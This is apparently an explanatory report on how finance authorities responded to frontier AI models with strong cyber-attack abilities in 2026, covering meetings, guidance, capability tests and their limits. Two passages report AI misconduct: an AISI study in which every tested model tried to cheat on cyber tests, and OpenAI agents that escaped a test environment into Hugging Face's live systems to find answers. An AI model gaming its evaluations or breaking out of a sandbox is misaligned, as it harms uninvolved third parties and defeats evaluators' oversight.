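# How central banks, finance ministries and regulators respond to announced frontier AI capabilities, and whether their responses last

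## What finance authorities can do about an AI announcement

Finance authorities are the central banks, finance ministries and supervisory bodies that keep a country's banks, insurers, markets and payment systems working. Since the spring of 2026, their work has included responding, often within days, to AI developers' announcements. The main case began on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time). It could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and which does research for them, lists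 responses by September from authorities in 11 jurisdictions. Officials had made speeches, convened banks, written letters and set up task forces, but had generally not written new rules.

### Who the authorities are

A central bank sets interest rates, lends to banks that run short of cash and usually oversees the payment system. A finance ministry is part of the government and can propose laws. A supervisor examines individual financial firms and can require them to fix weaknesses. In many countries, the central bank is also a supervisor.

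Countries divide financial supervision differently. In Britain, the Bank of England supervises banks and large insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, while the Financial Conduct Authority polices how firms treat customers and markets. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The United States splits supervision among so many agencies that Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to bring them together. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, whose ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the other banking regulators and the two markets regulators, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

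Several international bodies write standards for these national authorities, but none can make law. The Basel Committee covers banks, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors covers insurers. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 crisis, watches for risks that cross borders.

None of these bodies licenses AI developers. They have power over financial firms, but only patchy power over the outside companies those firms depend on (third-party providers). The US Council acknowledged in its report that American regulators have "varying degrees of authority" over these providers. It asked Congress to give one of its members, the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, adequate power to examine such providers. So when a developer announces an alarming capability, a finance authority can usually act only on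 the banks that the capability might harm.

### Why a model built outside finance concerns them

Banks run much of the same software, rent computing from the same few cloud companies and send payments over the same networks. A vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) in any of these therefore affects many banks at once. For years, banks were protected mainly because scarce experts needed weeks to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. In that time, the software's maker could issue a repair, or patch, and banks could test and install it on a schedule.

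Crisanto and colleagues report that this window has shrunk from weeks to minutes. They also cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that defenders have not sped up to match. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US cyber agency's critical list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

If an attacker finds the flaw first, every bank that uses the same product is exposed at once. Banks can work around an outage at another bank, but not easily when they are down too. The International Monetary Fund described this danger as one of correlated failures in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). Its analysis suggests that extreme losses could leave firms short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. In a letter to G20 ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, Governor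 of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

A bank that uses an AI model in its own work also risks losing access to it. Australia's banking supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), uses the term "sovereign access" risk for the possibility that a foreign government's decision about a provider could stop a bank's critical processes.

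Experts disagree about how much a model like Mythos adds to all this. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer, Frost and colleagues (2026) accept that such models help defenders as well as attackers but think the costs may favour attackers. They estimate that a full attack chain costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Crisanto and colleagues summarise the views of other experts, who argue that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to choose a target, stay inside the system and avoid detection, and most breaches still begin with weak passwords or old, unpatched flaws.

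One case gives some support to both camps. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used two ordinary commercial AI products to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take more than 150 gigabytes of data. AI let one person do a team's work before Mythos existed, but standard controls could have closed many of the security gaps. On either view, the practical advice for a bank is to patch faster and rehearse recovery. The disagreement matters more to the authorities, because it affects whether they need new powers or only need to use their existing ones more urgently.

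### Where authorities stood before April 2026

Six months before Mythos, the official position was to monitor the risks of AI and encourage its use. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, published a statement on AI and cybersecurity on 6 October. It identified the right dangers, including automated development of attacks and an incident at one AI provider that affects many financial firms. But the group said it was setting no guidance or regulatory expectations, and it gave firms questions to consider, such as whether their incident plans allowed for AI-enhanced attacks. The US Council favoured adoption more strongly. Its December 2025 report has a chapter on "harnessing" AI, which mainly recommends a working group to look for valuable uses, monitor risks and identify "regulatory impediments" to adoption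 by financial firms. The chapter briefly mentions misuse by malicious actors near the end. In remarks published by the US Treasury, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as progress that the Council no longer described nearly every major market as a vulnerability. According to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for 'robust' use of AI in banking*, he told Congress in February 2026 that he wanted "robust" use of AI in banking, reached gradually, but that state and non-state actors could turn AI into a risk.

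Some of the arrangements made to promote AI adoption also proved useful in responding to the Mythos announcement. US Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes the Council's roundtables as a search for the highest-value uses of AI, but their programme also included cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity roundtable on 1 May, less than four weeks after the announcement, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for regular communication with banks of all sizes.

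### The releases of 2026

The table below follows the timeline compiled by Crisanto and colleagues, with one correction. They record the June restriction as a cut-off for non-US citizens. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
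|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing, a restricted access programme for organisations that it has approved |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the general public |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing; the White House issues an executive order on AI innovation and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to Glasswing members |
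| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic suspends both for all customers |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to trusted partners only |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale. That rating means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI planned to open the model to paying customers within days and limit its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

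Google unveiled its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October. Anthropic followed on 9 November with Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations, as CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports. Google added the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) also mentions a separate cyber version for vetted professionals. These models and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were the leading public models in early December 2026.

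Mythos Preview was Anthropic's newest model of its class for only two months, so a letter to banks about that model alone would have been out of date before many of them had finished acting on it. Restricting access to a model also delays wider access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview in British government tests of expert-level cyber tasks, was on public sale 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In July the same testers estimated that the best openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

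### The range of responses

The weakest response is a public remark. A governor or minister can make one on the day of the announcement, without a vote or consultation, and can just as easily stop raising the subject. Bank directors still give the remark some weight when the speaker's institution examines their bank.

A meeting takes more effort from both the authorities and the banks. A ministry, central bank or supervisor can call banks in within days, as Japan's finance ministry did with the central bank and the Financial Services Agency. But meetings can lapse without anyone deciding to end them, because someone has to arrange each one. Hong Kong and Singapore partly guarded against this by setting up standing task forces with the banks, although these also depend on people continuing to attend.

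Guidance is an official statement of what an authority expects, and does not itself create a legal duty. Issuing it takes weeks because the authority has to agree on a text. APRA's letter to its industry came 23 days after the Mythos announcement, and a joint statement by the British authorities came after 38 days. The authority that issued guidance can withdraw it without a legislature's approval, so a change of leadership may be enough to end it. While the guidance is in force, examiners can ask a firm why it did not follow it, and most banks will take that question seriously.

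A supervisor can go further and demand a particular plan or repair from a firm under a law already in force. The ECB, for example, can do this under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Only the authority responsible for the firm can make the demand, and only within its statutory powers, but it can act in days or weeks because the legal duty already exists. Inspection capacity often limits supervisors more than the law does. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than its full reviews. A supervisor can withdraw a demand, and a court can overturn it, but the underlying law stays in force.

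A new binding rule must come from a legislature or an agency it has authorized to make rules. Drafting and consultation take many months and often years. The European Commission, for example, proposed DORA in 2020, more than four years before firms had to comply. Repeal requires a similar procedure, which protects good rules but also prolongs bad or outdated ones. Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities were reinforcing their existing cyber and resilience frameworks rather than creating a new regime for AI.

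The strongest response is to restrict the model itself, but finance authorities depend on others to do this. In June the US government used export controls, which belong to the Department of Commerce. The Treasury was at most one of several participants; Anthropic lists it among the offices it dealt with while the government prepared the executive order of 2 June. Such a restriction can take effect very quickly. Anthropic received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply at once, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government can lift a restriction just as abruptly, and lifted this one after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Developers also restrict their own models, as Anthropic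 did in April, but they can end those restrictions when they choose unless the law prevents it.

### What it means for a response to last

A forceful response is not necessarily durable, since the most forceful act of 2026 was over in less than three weeks. In this report, a response is durable if it is still in force, still applied and still affecting what firms do after attention has moved on. A response can meet some of these conditions without meeting all three. A letter may stay on an authority's website long after its examiners have stopped asking about it, or the examiners may keep asking while banks submit the same paperwork every year and change nothing.

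A response can end up in one of five ways:

- **Kept**, or unchanged. The US Council itself, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, still meets and still reports every year.
- **Hardened**, or turned into something more binding. The ECB began with public statements about frontier AI and then wrote to the chief executives of banks, a modest step in that direction.
- **Diluted**, or weakened. In November 2025 US regulators eased a post-2008 rule that makes the largest banks hold capital against even their safest assets, so that it would constrain them less often.
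- **Lapsed**, or left unused. The Council can place a large non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision, but the last of the four firms it had chosen left that regime in 2018, and the power stayed in the statute with nobody under it.
- **Reversed**, or formally undone. US regulators rescinded their own principles for managing climate-related financial risk, one of the changes that PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* lists.

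These labels are not judgments of merit. A restriction based on a mistake should be reversed, and the Council endorsed easing the capital rule because it believed the old version discouraged banks from trading US government debt.

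## Checking the developer's claim

Before choosing a response, officials have to judge whether the announcement is true, usually without access to the model. They can draw on the developer's own figures, tests by a government laboratory, outside benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and records of real attacks. Any of these can mislead, because developers gain from impressive results, test networks are easier to attack than banks, and incident records arrive months late.

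### The developer's own figures

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Crisanto and colleagues. It also reported that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. It had good reason to limit what it published, because details would have helped attackers, but this left officials unable to check most of the total. They could check a few examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with early access, counted about 2,000 bugs that it had found with the model, about 400 of them serious.

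In curl, a heavily audited code library maintained by volunteers, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outdid earlier tools. In June, the research group Epoch AI collected this and other public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that Anthropic had announced together, finding a flaw and turning a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit, and found strong evidence of a jump in the second skill.

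The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so more searching may explain much of the rise.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra give another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on this test, against 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests use different flaws, so memorised answers may not explain the whole drop from 100%. On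 the new test, which is still the better comparison to quote, GPT-6 Astra was more than three times as successful as its predecessor but failed most of the time.

### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models to which developers give it access. In the simpler of its two kinds of cyber test, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI first reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks. *A Mythos moment?*, which draws on a later AISI publication, gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The suite has only 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty, so a gap of under three points is too small to rank the two models.

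The harder tests are simulated networks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 computers, and a full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Testers placed the model inside the network, told it to attack and let it work alone. In April, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second network, which imitates the control systems of a power plant, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished the power plant network.

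Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version since 7 April, according to Epoch AI. AISI's first report had therefore described a weaker model than the one in use. Commentators who concluded that GPT-5.5 had already caught up with Mythos Preview were comparing it with the older version.

The tests are seriously limited, as AISI acknowledges, because nobody defends the simulated networks. The networks lack the monitoring tools that a bank would run, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained entry, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

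Other features of the tests understate what the models can do. AISI stopped each attempt on the networks after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point. AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limit, and the suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

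Checking success rates also requires reading what the model did. All five models in a later AISI study tried to get round the rules of cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Benchmarks from outside government

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful independent figures. University researchers designed this benchmark, although staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among its authors and Anthropic helped to run the tests of its own models. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities from widely used software. The model receives a known flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working attack. With the developers' safeguards and the software's standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120 and the next best model, GPT-5.4, in 54.

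The researchers did not count attacks that used a different flaw from the assigned one, which removed 69 of Mythos Preview's successes and 90 of GPT-5.5's. Some of the 898 flaws probably cannot lead to a full attack. The researchers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% can, and counting only those would raise Mythos Preview's success rate from 17% to about 27%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful cases with the standard defences switched back on, which is the more relevant test for a bank. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. GPT-5.4 succeeded in three cases and the other models in none. The defences stopped most of the attacks, but the best models got past them often enough that a bank could not rely on these defences alone.

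Experts also disagree about whether the spring models were a surprise. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, denies that there was a sudden jump, and in *The AI Security Landscape* it points to researchers who correctly forecast a year's progress on a software engineering test. That test does not measure attacks, so Epoch AI's evidence is more relevant. Officials need not settle the dispute, because even a capability that arrives on schedule needs a response if banks have not prepared for it.

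### The cost of an attack and the lag of open models

A capability threatens more banks when more people can afford it. *A Mythos moment?* estimates that an attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, assuming that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens at list prices. Other leading models, such as GPT-5.5, would cost about a fifth as much. AISI's later paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives much lower figures for test runs of the same length. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The earlier estimate for DeepSeek was $50 to $100. Because these figures differ so much, orders of magnitude are safer for officials to quote than exact prices.

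These prices are also per attempt. If Mythos Preview succeeds six times in ten, each completed takeover of the test network costs roughly $8,000 to $17,000. DeepSeek's run cost far less, but on average the model did not get as far as an Anthropic model released seven months earlier. None of these sums would deter an organised criminal group, so skill and access are the more important limits.

Access depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor users or take a model back once copies exist. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits the July estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model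 completed a takeover of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16.

By October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, according to the summaries on its page *Open-weight models*. Its method differed from AISI's, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. For banks this may matter more than the exact lag, because publishing a repair can help attackers exploit the flaw before the repair reaches users.

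### Which figures are out of date

Several of the spring figures still circulate although newer ones exist.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Newer figure | How to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of AISI's company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 in May | Best closed models: 6 and 7 of 10 by August | The April figure is superseded |
| Expert-level tasks | Mythos Preview: 73% | Mythos Preview: 68.6%; GPT-5.5: 71.4% | Use the later pair, and only for the spring models |
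| Turning known flaws into attacks | ExploitGym: 157 and 120 of 898 | GPT-6 Astra: 39.0% on OpenAI's test of recent flaws | ExploitGym describes the spring models; the tests are not comparable |
| Lag of open models in cyber skills | AISI in July: 4 to 7 months | Epoch AI in October: 6 to 7 months | Quote both, with their dates |

The biggest change since spring is that the tests now use current, real software and devices with no planted flaws. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges of this kind. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in an up-to-date mobile device. Officials can therefore no longer object that models succeed only when testers have planted flaws for them to find.

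The objection about strong defences has also weakened, but it still partly holds. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests the model broke through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The testers chose different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Officials cannot tell from either result how the model would perform against a large bank with a security team watching.

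### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept all these scores and still doubt that they matter much to a bank. Crisanto and colleagues cite experts who think weak passwords and old, unpatched flaws are the leading causes of breaches, and who expect AI mainly to save attackers time. If those experts are right, a supervisor who spends the year on frontier AI may neglect routine work that would prevent more harm.

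Sceptics also point out that Anthropic benefited from fear of its model, because a model too dangerous to sell attracts more attention than one that is merely better, and makes a place on the list of approved users more desirable. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026, compared with 30 and 10 times for OpenAI. No catastrophe followed when OpenAI then put GPT-5.5 on general sale, though its scores on several tests were comparable to those of Anthropic's model.

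The point about ordinary breaches is the strongest, but the data behind it are changing. In the Verizon figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite, attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and through stolen or misused credentials, previously the most common route, in 13%. Unrepaired flaws therefore matter as much as the sceptics say, but AI adds to the problem, because a model that quickly turns a known flaw into an attack makes every late repair more dangerous.

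The marketing charge is harder to settle, because nobody outside Anthropic knows its motives. The word counts prove little, since a company that publishes more about safety will use such words more often. But motive matters less once others have tested the model, and AISI and ExploitGym both found unusual ability. The charge does weaken the impression that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models, because GPT-5.5 came close on several tests and OpenAI announced it with much less alarm.

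ExploitGym partly explains why no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. When the researchers restored OpenAI's ordinary safeguards and used their standard instructions, the safeguards blocked every attempt to build an exploit. The safeguards may therefore have done as much to prevent a catastrophe as any weakness in the model. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that an open model would be safe if its users could remove the safeguards.

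### What real incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, including one of its unreleased models, on tasks based on ExploitGym. Instead of solving the tasks, the agents broke out of the test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. Hugging Face reported that the agents gained limited access to its internal data and credentials.

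The intrusion hit Hugging Face, a working company that had not agreed to take part, which shows that such abilities are not confined to laboratories. It is much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with a product on sale, because OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power. OpenAI later concluded that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days.

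Records of misuse point to a gradual change. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year before Mythos Preview. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it rated 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, and better detection could account for some of the rise.

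Public counts of flaws have similar problems. *A Mythos moment?* puts the number of critical vulnerabilities reported each day at about 10 in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. But the count also rises as the software industry grows and as more people look for flaws.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from banks. In November 2026 the ECB reported that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and September 2026, and that most had little impact. About a third of cyber incidents came from outside suppliers, according to a Reuters report carried by Income Magazine. Supervisors should therefore keep a good part of the inspection budget for failed updates and unreliable providers.

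This record is weaker evidence about the future. The period includes less than six months after the Mythos announcement, and for much of that time the strongest models were restricted or had safeguards. Attacks can also remain a small share of incidents while their number rises, if other failures rise too. And a record of minor incidents cannot rule out a rare, severe one that hits many banks together. The ECB still wanted banks to tell customers to keep enough cash in case their bank was hit.

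### From a test score to a public statement

As of late May 2026, AISI's newest result was six takeovers in ten attempts. A central bank official who drafted the summary "AI can now take over a company's network in most cases" would need to revise nearly every part of it.

The results support "some attempts" but not "in most cases", because ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate. Six successes are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. For GPT-5.5's three successes, the range is about 11% to 60%. These ranges also overlap too much for the official to rank the two models on this test.

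The official has to replace "a company's network" with "a small, undefended simulated network that testers had already given the model access to". The official can then look for a second source on defences, such as ExploitGym, where standard protections stopped most of the attacks but some still succeeded. This evidence supports calling the danger to a well-defended bank unproven, but not ruling it out.

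The last question is who can use the capability. GPT-5.5 was already on public sale and had completed the same network, so the statement should not be about Mythos Preview alone. The official might end up with this:

British government testers gave leading AI models access to a small simulated company network, and in some attempts the models took it over without human help. More than one developer now has a model that can do this. The network had no active defenders, so we do not know whether these models could do the same to a well-defended bank. Banks should still expect to have less time to repair flaws in their systems.

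A banker can object to the advice in the last sentence, but would find it hard to dispute the facts. The official would need to update those facts by December, when a downloadable model had completed the network once and GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in real products. The statement should also mention the ECB's finding, because an official who reports only the alarming evidence will lose the trust of the banks' own security staff.

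### Believing too much and dismissing too much

Officials who trust a claim too readily repeat test results without their conditions. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, came close to this in July. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it wrote that the latest models could complete all steps of AISI's company network, where models from late 2025 had averaged 34%. This compares a best attempt with an average, and the passage doesn't mention the failed attempts or the absence of defenders. The ESRB also called the models a source of systemic risk, though it acknowledged in a footnote that data on their real-world use were limited.

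The ESRB's conclusion may still be right, since banks do share software and suppliers. But a bank's engineers will spot the weak step in its argument and may then discount the sound advice that follows. Staff at an authority make the same error when they treat one company's product as the whole threat, or demand emergency reports from the people who should be installing patches.

Dismissing too much of a developer's claim is harder to notice because it looks like prudence. An official may ask for proof that a model has stolen from a bank, which would exist only after the theft. Or the official may keep quoting an early, unimpressive result, such as the one from curl, after better tests have appeared. At a bank, the sign is that the board has discussed frontier AI, yet repairs take as long as they did the year before and the recovery plan still assumes one attack at a time.

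A trial on an institution's own systems can correct both errors. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. A supervisor without access to a frontier model can ask a bank that has it to run a similar trial. The useful results are how many serious faults the model found, how many the bank already knew about, and how many days the repairs took.

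## Calling in the banks and speaking in public

On Tuesday 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury and warned them about Mythos Preview. Over the next two weeks, Canadian officials held their own meeting, the governor of the Bank of England spoke about the model in striking terms, and a British industry group said firms were ready.

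### The meeting of 7 April

Bessent and Powell could assemble the bankers quickly because most were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank probably needed the warning least because it already had access to the model through Project Glasswing.

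Neither side published a record of what was said. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that it was meant to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They also thought Powell's presence mattered. The Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and a warning from Bessent alone might have looked like part of that dispute, but with Powell there it looked like a concern about the financial system.

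The meeting stayed private for two days, until Bloomberg reported it on Thursday 9 April. The Fed declined to comment and the Treasury did not respond, but Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in an interview with Fox News. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he said that Bessent had brought the bankers over and gone through the cyber risks with them.

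Hassett also told Fox that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, so they may have had some understanding. But Hassett made a company's decision about its own product sound like a government safeguard, and the agreement he described did not cover OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 less than two weeks later.

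In June, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure exposed, including the Fed's own payment systems. Bessent then took a more active part in AI policy. The warnings may also have been a motive for the April meeting, but Mueller connects them to Bessent's wider role and doesn't say that they caused the meeting.

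The Fed had to protect its own systems as well as warn the banks. It runs Fedwire, which banks use to send each other money instantly and which carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. A few private systems do similar work, but they could not handle all the traffic if Fedwire failed. Banks had been working with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money in an outage.

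### Bailey's remarks and the spring meetings

Canada's finance ministry, central bank and main banks met on Friday 10 April. A ministry spokesperson confirmed that they had discussed cybersecurity and Anthropic's model.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, was less restrained. At Columbia University on 14 April, he said the war in the Gulf had seemed the latest big challenge until "you wake up to find that Anthropic may have found a way to crack" cyber risk wide open, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He thought this had happened "last Friday". Anthropic had made its announcement on the Tuesday, and Friday was the morning after Bloomberg's story. If he remembered correctly, he may have grasped the importance of the news only after a leak about someone else's meeting.

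Bailey hedged his claim ("may have found") and also said that much about the threat was still unknown, according to City AM's *Bank of England*. But the vivid phrase spread much more widely than the caveat, as he could have expected.

That week, ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Mythos dominated their discussions, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. They had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, said cyber risk would be essential to the international agenda for the next few months. Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, praised Anthropic as a responsible company but said no framework existed to govern such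 models.

Few of the Europeans had been able to test the claims. An executive at a big bank said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic was right, but that it was too early to know. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his organisation was still "contemplating what is the right answer", though it had been hiring cyber specialists. American bank chiefs were already using the model and sounded more cheerful. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, one of the executives summoned on 7 April, called AI "our friend", and Dimon said the model had revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing.

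The meetings put the subject on the international agenda, but some regulators doubted that governments could agree on a joint response while they disagreed about so much else. Bailey said that if authorities write rules too early, they may miss the target or distort the technology's development, and if they wait too long, they may lose control of it.

### The claim that British firms were "prepared"

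On 22 April, eight days after Bailey's speech, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) met to discuss the new models. The group brings together British financial authorities, firms and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, then announced that the industry was "prepared for these developments", as James (2026) reported for Reuters.

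The co-chairs also advised firms to keep up effective practices, use AI in their own defences, look for ways to automate their responses and read recent guidance from the industry's global information-sharing centre. The group would meet again in early May with more firms.

Bailey's warning and the group's reassurance can both be true if "prepared" means that firms have plans and know whom to call. But the word could also be taken to mean more than that, and the co-chairs gave no measure to support a stronger claim, such as how quickly firms could install an urgent repair. A trade body also has an obvious reason to reassure customers. Ingham (2026) recalls in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* that only the year before, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, had said the British financial system was "not prepared" for rising cyber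 and geopolitical threats.

The group's later work also makes the claim look too strong. By early June it had published guidance warning that firms might have to cut repair times from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). An industry that still has to make such a change is not fully prepared. The group did, however, hold a webinar in May and write the guidance, which is more follow-up than many meetings lead to.

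### Private or public, one model or many

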